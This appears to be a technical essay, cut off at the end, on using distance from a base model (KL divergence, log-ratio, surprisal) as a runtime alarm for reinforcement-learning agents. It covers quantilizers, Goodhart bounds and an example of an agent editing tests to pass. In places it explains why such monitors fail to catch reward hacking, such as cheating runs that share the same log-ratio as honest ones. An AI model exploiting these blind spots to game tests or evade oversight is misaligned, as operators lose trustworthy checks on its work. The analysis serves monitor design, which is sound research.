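# Distance from the base model as a runtime warning signal for agents trained by reinforcement learning

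## What the signal measures and how it is computed

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by writing commands, which may run code, search the web or edit files. The model reads the result of each command before writing the next, and continues until it finishes or runs out of turns. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces about a word long or shorter. After each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

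Developers train such an agent in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly written by people, which produces the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate demonstrations, such as recorded sessions of successful tool use. In reinforcement learning (RL), it acts on its own, a reward function scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. The trained model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next action.

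The reward in that last stage usually depends on success at the task, not on whether a person would have done it the same way. RL can therefore lead a model to strategies that appear nowhere in human text, and some of those could be harmful in ways nobody listed beforehand. The base model seems a natural reference for detecting them because it learned from people, so an action to which it gives a tiny probability may be one that people don't take. A monitor could compute that probability while the agent works and raise an alarm when it falls too low, without anyone having to describe bad behaviour in advance.

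### Likely, human-like and safe

This reasoning treats likely, human-like and safe actions as the same thing. An action is *likely* when the base model gives it a high probability in its context, *human-like* when a person in the same position might well do it, and *safe* when it does no serious harm. Software can compute how likely an action is, but deciding whether it is human-like or safe requires a judgement about the world.

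Text that a model rates as likely can be text that no person would write. Decoding methods that search for high-probability strings, such as beam search, can produce repetition and other artefacts, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ordinary human choices can also be improbable. If someone names a folder after their cat, any model will give that name a low probability because there are so many names for cats.

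Safety is even less closely related to likelihood. Pretraining data contains many examples of people writing phishing emails, covering up mistakes and lying. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists offensiveness, social bias and dishonesty among the flaws that language models reproduce. A base model can therefore assign a substantial probability to a harmful action and a low probability to a harmless one, such as an unusual but correct shortcut in a program. A distance score measures likelihood, so a monitor can use it to judge the other two properties only to the extent that they track likelihood in the given setting.

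### Surprisal, log-ratio and KL divergence

Write $h$ for the context (everything the agent has read and written so far), $a$ for the token that came next, $\pi$ for the policy, and $\pi_0$ for the reference model, meaning whichever model one compares the policy with. The *surprisal* of the token is minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model:

$$s(a\mid h) = -\ln \pi_0(a\mid h)$$

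Surprisal computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has surprisal 0, and each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.7. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. An average of 4.6 nats gives a perplexity of about 100, so the reference model predicted the text about as well as a uniform guess among 100 tokens would.

Surprisal ignores the policy altogether. The *log-ratio* brings it in:

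$$\ell(a\mid h)=\ln \pi(a\mid h)-\ln \pi_0(a\mid h)$$

Rearranging gives $s = \ell + (-\ln \pi(a\mid h))$. The surprisal is the log-ratio plus the token's surprisal under the policy itself. The second term is never negative, so the log-ratio can't exceed the surprisal. At equal thresholds on single tokens, every token that triggers a log-ratio alarm therefore also triggers a surprisal alarm.

If the policy gives a token probability 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.01, the token's surprisal under the base model is −ln 0.01, about 4.6 nats, and the log-ratio is ln 90, about 4.5. If both models give the token 0.01, the surprisal is still 4.6 but the log-ratio is 0. The results for these and two further cases, with an alarm set at an arbitrary 3 nats, are as follows.

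| Policy's probability | Base model's probability | Surprisal | Log-ratio | Which score raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.5 | both |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0 | surprisal only |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | neither |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −3.9 | neither |

Where the agent gave the token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gave it 0.01, RL made the token likely. Where both models gave 0.01, the agent drew a rare token by chance, such as the cat's name, and RL was not the cause. The log-ratio is better for someone who wants to know what RL changed, because it stays at zero for these chance draws. Surprisal is better for someone who is worried about any strange action, whether or not RL caused it, and who can accept more alarms. Both scores stay low when both models gave 0.9, so neither detects harmful actions that the base model would readily have taken too. A one-sided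 alarm also misses the case in the bottom row, where the agent did something that training had made very unlikely.

The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio over the tokens that the policy might produce:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\pi_0(a\mid h)}$$

If the token with probability 0.9 under the policy and 0.01 under the base model has only one alternative, that alternative has probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.99 under the base model. The two log-ratios are about 4.5 and −2.3, so the KL divergence is 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 2.3, or about 3.8 nats. The KL divergence is never negative, even though single log-ratios can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the models in this example gives about 2.2 nats instead. The order used here gives large values when the policy puts probability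 where the base model puts almost none, which is the case a monitor needs to detect.

For whole texts, the sum runs over infinitely many possible strings. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes exact computation as intractable for an arbitrary pair of models, so practitioners sample texts from the policy and average their log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it sometimes falls below zero. A researcher can average over many episodes, but a runtime monitor has only one, so the number that engineers often call "the KL" is really a single noisy log-ratio.

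A monitor with both models' full distributions at a token position can do better by comparing them directly, whichever token the agent drew. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) does this for reasoning models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between the two and averages the results. It is symmetric, never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), and stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability. Such zeros are common because researchers often lack the memory to store probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

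### From training penalty to monitor

The log-ratio entered this field as a tool for training. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, had a network that predicted the next note in a melody, and they wanted to improve its wandering tunes with rules from music theory. The rules were incomplete, and plain RL would have overwritten what the network had learned from real music. So they kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network as a "prior policy" and trained the other copy to maximise

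$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]/c - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $c$ a constant that sets the balance. The idea came from a branch of control theory known as KL control. The same recipe also worked on text encodings of molecules, where it raised the share of valid ones.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, carried the penalty over to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Their reward came from a second model, which they had trained on human choices between texts, and they subtracted a multiple of the log-ratio from it:

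$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The penalty is meant to keep the policy's output varied and within the range of texts where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human raters were not instructed to judge. Runs with the same $\beta$ ended at quite different distances, so some experiments used a fixed target KL, and a controller adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update. One such target was 8 nats over a 24-token continuation, or a third of a nat per token.

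A year later, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts before running RL, and they measured the penalty from this fine-tuned model instead of the base model. The change affects how to read distances today, because the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now gives the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as a common reference. The textbook also describes how implementations apply a log-ratio penalty to each token, while the reward-model score usually comes at the end of the response. Training code with such a penalty therefore already computes the quantity that a monitor would need.

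Korbak and colleagues worked out what the penalty does in the limit. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text and the model collapses. With it, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, and taking logarithms gives a useful reading of the log-ratio:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{\beta}-\ln Z$$

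Here $x$ is a whole text and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a fully optimised policy, the log-ratio of a text is therefore its reward, rescaled and shifted. A high log-ratio indicates a high reward, but doesn't show whether the text deserved it. Real training stops short of this optimum, and many recent agent recipes have dropped the penalty, so the formula is only a guide.

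A monitor uses the same arithmetic as the penalty, but applies it to one episode of a finished agent, in a situation that training may never have covered. The penalty applies to averages over training prompts, and only during training. If one response in a thousand has a log-ratio of 800 nats, it adds only 0.8 to the average, which would hardly show on a training curve, but a monitor is meant to catch that response. Developers can also measure the KL without penalising it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert shows an RL run with $\beta$ set to zero in which the software still logged the KL to the reference model. He adds that engineers watch this curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Once developers feed a monitor's score back into training, however, it becomes a penalty, and the agent learns to keep the score low, either by behaving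 better or in some other way.

### Scoring an agent while it runs

A logger records every token the agent produces, together with its context. The reference model then processes this text in a single pass, without generating anything, to compute the probability of each token given those before it. The log-ratio also requires the policy's probabilities, which the agent's own software can save during sampling. The monitor takes logarithms, subtracts them if it uses the log-ratio, sums or averages the results over an action or an episode, and compares the resulting value with a threshold. Lambert's version of the scoring takes six lines of code.

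The operator has to set the alarm threshold from ordinary runs. For example, they might score a few thousand harmless episodes and choose the level that 1% of them exceed. This keeps the false-positive rate at 1% as long as the agent's work stays the same.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) came close to this procedure in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, although they wanted to explain what training does, they worked on stored runs, and they weren't looking for misbehaviour. They took agents based on the open model Qwen3, before and after RL, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They held the history fixed at each turn and computed the surprisal of the whole action under the starting model, adding over its tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$:

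$$s(a_t\mid h_t)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln \pi_0(w_j\mid h_t,w_{<j})$$

The RL agent's actions averaged 12.20 nats and the starting model's own actions averaged 10.25, but the two sets of values overlapped heavily. The log-ratio, added up turn by turn, reached about 228 nats in successful runs of the RL agent and about 26 in successful runs of the starting model.

The 12.20 and the 228 measure different things. The 12.20 is a surprisal on action tokens alone. The 228 is a log-ratio on complete responses, including reasoning, summed over as many as 50 turns. Spread over 50 turns, it is only about 4.6 nats per turn. Small differences do accumulate, so it is partly right that single actions look ordinary while whole episodes stand out, but how much of the 228 comes from the reasoning text is unknown.

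The 26 is odd because the starting model's own text, averaged over everything it might write, must have a log-ratio of zero or less, for the same reason that a KL divergence can't be negative. The figure is probably positive because Zhu and colleagues counted only successes here and used sampling settings that sharpen the distribution and cut off its improbable tail, so the runs came from a slightly different distribution than the one used to score them. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this sampling mismatch by building the sharpening into the reference model itself. A monitor that skips this step has a shifted baseline, which is another reason to calibrate on real runs rather than theory.

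### Choices that change the score

The biggest choice is which model to use as the reference. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is usually the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues use "base" to mean the checkpoint where their agent training began. Its name lacks the "-Base" suffix that Qwen gives to models with only pretraining, so it had probably already been through a good deal of post-training. Distance from such a model shows only what the last stage of RL changed. If earlier training on demonstrations taught a bad habit, both models share it and the log-ratio is near zero.

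The term "base model" is also becoming less clear, because developers may now add agent data before SFT. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) explains that pretraining data usually contains almost no agent interactions. The team, at NVIDIA, therefore adds a "midtraining" stage of up to 500 billion tokens before SFT. About a tenth of that is recorded agent sessions, over a million of them, some from earlier teacher models. The SFT data that follows consists mostly of sessions generated by GLM-5.2. A reference model with this history gives high probability to what other AI agents do, so low surprisal under it indicates behavior that is ordinary for an agent, which can differ considerably from what is ordinary for a person.

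Using a purely pretrained model as the reference creates a different problem, because it may not know the agent's format. Agents work inside chat templates, with special markers for turns and a rigid syntax for tool calls. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the larger Qwen3-8B uses the correct template even as a base model, while Llama3.1-8B did not follow it until its output layer was also trained. In *IQuest-Q1*, IQuest Research (2026) added markers for reasoning and tool calls to midtraining, so the model sees them well before SFT. A reference model that can't handle the template will assign high surprisal to everything the agent does, good or bad. Singhal and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they scored agent sessions,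 and had to leave out the tool-call formatting, which "otherwise dominates the score".

Tool outputs need similar care. The agent chooses its commands, but the environment writes the replies. If $P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$ is the probability of a reply, it appears in the probability of the episode $\tau$ under both models and cancels:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\pi}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_0}(\tau)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}=\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

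The log-ratio of an episode needs only the agent's tokens, because the environment's reply probabilities are the same whichever model is acting and therefore cancel. Scoring the replies with the two language models would add two poor guesses about the environment. PyTorch's documentation of *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function for estimating KL, warns that the result no longer estimates a KL divergence when the tokens come from any source other than the sampled model. The environment's probabilities do not cancel in surprisal, so a file listing full of random identifiers could add hundreds of nats that the agent did not control.

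The replies must stay in the context, however, so if a web page tells the agent to delete a folder, the reference model has that instruction in its context too, and the deletion becomes less surprising. The agent's own reasoning has the same effect. Once the agent has written out a plan to delete the tests, the command that deletes them is easy to predict. A monitor can leave the reasoning out of the reference model's context, but then every action looks more surprising, including the sensible ones.

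An action's surprisal can be totaled or averaged over its tokens. Suppose one token in a 50-token command has a surprisal of 4.6 nats and the others have 0.1 each. The total is 9.5 nats and the average is 0.19. A routine 500-token file edit at 0.1 nats per token totals 50 nats. A threshold on totals flags the edit first because totals grow with length, while a threshold on averages may miss the unusual token in the command because the other 49 dilute it. Using the highest single-token surprisal avoids both problems, but it can flag an action because of a harmless, rare token such as a cat's name. It isn't always clear whether a published figure is a total or an average. Zhu and colleagues call their 12.20 nats a per-token value, but their formula adds over the action. The formula must be the right description, because 12.2 nats per token would be a perplexity of about 200,000, which is worse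 than guessing uniformly at random from Qwen3's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens.

Token scores also depend on how an action is written. The commands `rm -rf build` and `rm -r -f build` delete the same folder, and a model may split its probability between them. Ideally, a monitor would use the action's total probability, summed over every way to write it, but nobody can list them all. The total can be approximated by sampling the reference model repeatedly from the same context and counting equivalent actions, though 100 samples are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million.

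Memory and speed matter more for a live monitor than for a study of stored runs. IQuest-Q1 has 320 billion parameters, so a reference model of equal size means holding another 320 billion in memory. Scoring an action is faster than generating it because the model processes all the tokens at once. But to stop an irreversible command, the monitor has to finish scoring before the command runs, which delays every turn. To limit this delay, an operator could score only the actions that change something.

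The two scores require different access. Surprisal requires only the text and a reference model, so an outsider can compute it with any open-weight model. The log-ratio also requires the policy's own probabilities for the same tokens, which a company selling access to an agent may not disclose. A reference model from another family will often also split the text into different tokens, so the probabilities can't be compared token by token. Singhal and colleagues and the *IQuest-Q1* team both report bits per byte on agent sessions, which is surprisal in base-2 logarithms divided by the length of the text in bytes. This measure is comparable across tokenisers, but an outsider who has only surprisal can't separate what RL introduced from what was already rare.

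## Theory: what a small distance guarantees

If an operator could measure the KL divergence between an agent and its base model exactly, a small value would guarantee some limits on harm, whatever the task and however RL had changed the agent. These limits are weaker than one might hope, and they depend on whether the divergence is small on average over many episodes or capped in each one.

### A bound on rare events

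Take any event that an episode either contains or doesn't, such as the deletion of a user's files. Let $q$ be its probability when the reference model acts in the agent's place, and $p$ its probability when the policy acts. Let $D$ be the KL divergence over whole episodes, which is the sum of the KL at each step, averaged over the situations the policy reaches. Then

$$p\,\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\; D$$

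The bound follows from splitting the sum that defines $D$ into episodes with the event and episodes without it. Episodes with the event contribute $p\ln(p/q)$ plus $p$ times a second KL divergence, between the two models' distributions over those episodes alone. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping this second term cannot raise the total. Dropping the matching term for the other episodes and adding what remains gives the bound. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that grouping outcomes together never increases KL divergence.

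There is no neat formula for $p$, but one can solve for the largest value numerically.

| Total KL | Largest $p$ if $q$ is 1 in 100 | Largest $p$ if $q$ is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% |
| 10 nats | no limit | 76% |

A KL limit of 1 nat allows an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model to happen in almost a tenth of the policy's episodes. Once $D$ reaches $\ln(1/q)$, which is 13.8 nats for that event, the policy could cause it every time. The target of 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for a 24-token continuation would allow it 63% of the time. For the command-line agent that Zhu and colleagues scored, the log-ratio averaged about 228 nats over a successful episode. If the KL is anywhere near that, the bound would allow the policy to cause, in every episode, any event that the reference model causes more often than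 once in $10^{99}$ episodes.

The bound is this loose because the distance is an average over episodes, so the log-ratio of bad episodes is weighted by how often they occur. At the 1-nat limit, a bad episode can have a log-ratio of 11.5 nats while the others have about −0.1.

Similar limits apply to harm measured on a scale instead of as a yes-or-no event. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if a reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference model (tails no heavier than a bell curve's, with spread $\sigma$), its average can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D}$. At a distance of ten nats, the average can therefore rise by at most about $4.5\sigma$, whichever training algorithm the developers use. The same bound applies to a harm score with such tails.

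### The log-ratio as evidence

The log-ratio also measures evidence about which model wrote a text. If $L_n$ is the sum of the log-ratios of the first $n$ tokens, its exponential is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is under the policy than under the reference model. When the policy writes the text, $L_n$ grows on average by the KL at each step. When the reference model writes it, the likelihood ratio averages 1, and the chance that it *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

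This gives a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains such tests as betting. A bettor stakes money against a hypothesis, and each new observation multiplies the bettor's wealth. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy can make that wealth grow consistently, so the test rejects the hypothesis when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ times the original stake. The probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most $\alpha$, no matter when the test stops. Here the hypothesis is that the base model wrote the text, and the wealth is the likelihood ratio.

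The test is fast. An error rate of one in a million requires 13.8 nats. At roughly 4.6 nats per turn, the test would need three turns from Zhu and colleagues' agent. It would need about 1,400 tokens from an agent that RL had barely changed, with a KL of 0.01 nats per token.

The operator already knows that the agent isn't the base model. Any agent that RL has changed will eventually set off the alarm, however well it behaves, so an alarm shows only that training happened. The error rate of one in a million applies only to false alarms on the base model, which isn't running. Even for the base model, that rate holds only if the probabilities match the sampling settings. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the starting model's own successful runs averaged about 26 nats, enough to set off the alarm.

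The operator wants to know whether the agent has stopped behaving as it usually does. The ideal score would compare an action's probability under the agent's normal behaviour with its probability under a misbehaving version of the agent. Nobody has a model of the misbehaving version, so the base model stands in for it. Distance from the base model is useful only where misbehaviour pushes that distance outside the agent's normal range.

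The width of that range affects how easily one bad action can be detected. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless 50-turn episodes average 228 nats with a standard deviation of 40. One bad action that adds 11.5 nats shifts the total by 0.3 standard deviations, too little to notice. If the turns vary independently, each has a standard deviation of about 5.7, so the same 11.5 nats shifts its turn's score by two standard deviations. The action stands out more at this level, but if the turns follow a bell curve, about one harmless turn per episode will score that far above average by chance.

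The normal range probably needs a floor as well as a ceiling. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested this in training, with single responses from the small Qwen3-1.7B model. Ordinary RL on checkable instructions raised the share of constraints met from 22% to 41%, but response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and the text became far less likely under the reference model. Adding a bonus for keeping that likelihood within a range set from the model before RL kept quality at 4.01, but the share of constraints met rose only to 29%. Without the range's lower limit, quality again fell to 2.16. Without its upper limit, quality fell to 3.51 even though the text became more likely, so a high reference likelihood can also be a sign of gaming.

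### Quantilizers: a cap on the ratio itself

The event bound is weak because KL is an average. A cap on the largest likelihood ratio gives a much stronger guarantee. Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with such a cap, which she called a quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks actions from a reference distribution by their proxy reward, keeps the best fraction $f$, and picks one at random in proportion to its reference probability. The reference distribution could, for example, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

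Keeping a fraction $f$ of the probability and rescaling it to 1 multiplies each surviving action's probability by at most $1/f$. For any harm $c(a)\ge 0$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[c]$$

A quantilizer with $f=0.1$ causes at most ten times the reference's expected harm, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains in announcing Taylor's work. If the reference deletes files once in a million episodes, the quantilizer deletes them at most once in 100,000. Its KL from the reference is about 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats would, by itself, allow the deletion in 20% of episodes. Relying on the tenfold bound requires knowing that the reference rarely takes harmful actions, but not which actions are harmful.

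A runtime monitor can borrow the argument. Suppose it stops every episode before the log-ratio exceeds a threshold $c$. Each harmful episode that gets through is then at most $e^{c}$ times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and adding these episodes up gives

$$P_{\pi}(\text{harm and no alarm})\;\le\; e^{c}\,P_{\pi_0}(\text{harm})$$

This guarantee applies to a live monitor however the agent came to misbehave, but it is useful only if the threshold is low. If an operator sets the threshold at 230 nats so that an agent like Zhu and colleagues' can do its ordinary work, the bound includes a factor of $10^{100}$ and guarantees nothing. An alarm calibrated on the agent's normal range may still work, but only experiments can show whether it does.

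Long tasks cause similar trouble for quantilizers. If an agent quantilizes each of 50 turns separately with $f=0.1$, the per-turn caps of $1/f=10$ multiply to $10^{50}$. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One remedy is to quantilize over whole plans, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a version of this in multi-step problems.

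Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee holds only if the part of the designer's goal that the proxy leaves out has an upper limit, which roughly means that it consists of harms to avoid. If that part can also contain unlimited benefits, the reference's average may look acceptable only because large gains offset large losses, and a quantilizer may discard the gains and keep the losses. In that case, only plain imitation of the reference has a guarantee.

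Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simple games. In all three, an RL agent that maximised the proxy gamed it and did badly on the true score, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where the player controls a hopping robot, and only at $f=0.01$. In the pinball game, the only one where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

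Best-of-$n$ sampling is an easy way to get a similar cap from a language model. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so no response can become more than $n$ times as likely. Mroueh proves, under mild conditions, that the KL is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.4 nats for ten samples.

### KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update

RL doesn't cap the ratio, but the KL penalty determines which policy training aims for, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update, where the reference model is the prior (what one expects before seeing evidence) and the exponentiated reward is the evidence. Halving $\beta$ squares the weight, which is equivalent to seeing the same evidence twice.

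When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with its failures filtered out as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. Suppose a base model cheats on a coding task by editing the tests in 1% of its runs and always passes that way, while its honest runs pass 20% of the time. About 20.8% of all runs pass. After filtering, cheating runs make up 0.01/0.208, or 4.8%, of the total, nearly five times their original share.

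Every run that passes has become 1/0.208 times as likely, a log-ratio of 1.57 nats. Honest and cheating runs that pass share this log-ratio, so a log-ratio alarm can't separate them at any threshold. Surprisal might, if the cheating runs are less likely under the base model. Because the reward favours cheating, cheating can increase fivefold at a KL of 1.57 nats.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, turned this into a general result for RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as passed tests. They assume that a response follows one of a fixed set of paths, each with its own rates of success and safety. The ideal policy's change in safety is then at most

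$$\frac{\left|\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s,w)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

where $s$ is a path's safety rate and $w$ its exponentiated success rate. If safety and success are independent under the reference model, safety doesn't change at all, and in the worst case a chi-squared divergence limits the change. Independence may be reasonable for a model that learns algebra. It is much less plausible for an agent whose unsafe shortcuts help it finish, and those are the agents that most need a monitor.

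The Bayesian reading also shows how far an agent needs to move. If the starting model solves a task one time in ten, filtering out its failures moves it only 2.3 nats. The 228 nats in Zhu and colleagues' successful runs are about a hundred times that. Some tasks were surely harder, and the sampling settings inflate the figure, but most of the distance probably comes from changes that success didn't require, such as different wording in the reasoning, which are noise for a monitor.

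### When the reward has heavy tails

Most real rewards are imperfect, and people usually hope that a KL penalty will limit the damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied when it does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty limits the damage depends on how often $X$ takes extreme values when the reference model is acting.

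A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$, as with stock returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high means and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it.

The construction moves a little probability far out into the tail. A policy can raise the average reward by at least 100 by getting more than a million in one episode out of 10,000. If the reference model exceeds a reward $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, a heavy tail, it gets more than a million with probability $10^{-18}$. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 moves the policy about 0.003 nats from the reference model. If the probability of exceeding $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same change would move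 the policy about 100 nats.

The result carries over to language models because generating text only appends tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. When the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while their true utility stays at the base model's level. The proof doesn't transfer directly to an agent in a random environment, because the agent can't choose the environment's random outcomes.

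If the error $X$ and the true utility $V$ are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty eventually raises true utility without limit. Independence is a strong condition, and the result can fail without it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but is nonzero only where utility lies between −1 and 1. Selecting for an ever higher proxy then favors responses in that range, whose utility is mediocre.

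A per-episode alarm could detect the policy in the heavy-tailed example above, provided the agent's ordinary episodes stay near the base model. One episode in 10,000 has a reward above a million, and its log-ratio is about 32 nats, while the log-ratios of the rest are close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and a smaller one (1.4 billion). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-reward strings found only strings with modest rewards that Llama would almost never write. A policy that wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than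 0.03 in average reward.

These measurements make the worst case look unlikely for those two models, but they covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the measurements didn't test independence, which Kwa and colleagues expect to fail in practice. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. It doesn't apply to pass-or-fail rewards, because a bounded reward can't have heavy tails, although the test-editing example shows that such rewards can still favour cheating. An agent that trades stocks for profit has no such bound on its reward, so the reward could have heavy tails. Clipping the reward would remove them, but the agent would then have no incentive to stop a loss from growing past the clipping limit.

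The tails of the reward distribution can also change during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a small model under a KL penalty to attack a reward model with arbitrary token sequences, the upper tail of its rewards grew heavier. The reward it was optimising kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the same text rose and then fell.

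They compared the KL penalty with one based on the Rényi divergence:

$$D_{\alpha}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this divergence becomes KL. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to large ratios, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity only the largest ratio counts, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps. At $\alpha=2$ and $\alpha=4$, the separate score levelled off instead of falling. The setup was artificial, since the reward model never saw the prompts and the separate score came from another model rather than from people. Still, the result favours distance measures that respond to a few extreme ratios over an average that dilutes them.

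## Theory and a test: a base model is not the people it learned from

The guarantees for quantilizers and for capped log-ratios both depend on how often the reference model causes harm. An operator who wants human-like behaviour needs to know how often people would cause harm, but a base model only estimates what people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an RL agent exploits the errors in that estimate. It proves a result about an idealised learner and reports a small experiment with a real one.

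### The direction of the error

Let $\tau$ stand for the people whose behaviour the base model learned. Pretraining makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_0)$ small, and this divergence averages over what people do. The training loss therefore rises steeply when the model gives a low probability to something people did, but hardly changes when the model gives a little probability to something they never do. If the model gives total probability $q$ to such actions, the loss rises by $-\ln(1-q)$, which is about $q$. Cutting $q$ from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats. For a policy that always takes one of these actions, the same cut can double the log-ratio, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

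Safety depends on a different divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$, which averages over what the policy does. It is infinite if the policy has any chance of doing something no person would do. Cohen and colleagues prove that keeping both $\pi$ and $\tau$ close to the base model puts no limit on this divergence. Their example is a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose, for illustration, that people never choose yes, while the base model and the policy each choose it 0.5% of the time.

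| Divergence | What keeps it small | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| people from base model | pretraining | 0.005 nats |
| policy from base model | a KL penalty or a monitor | 0 |
| policy from people | nothing | infinite |

A log-ratio alarm would never go off here, even though the agent sometimes does something no person would do. If RL trained the agent to always choose yes, the log-ratio would still be only 5.3 nats.

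This holds for any kind of learner, but it shows only that the gap can exist. The size of the gap depends on how much probability a good imitator assigns to actions people would not take.

### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

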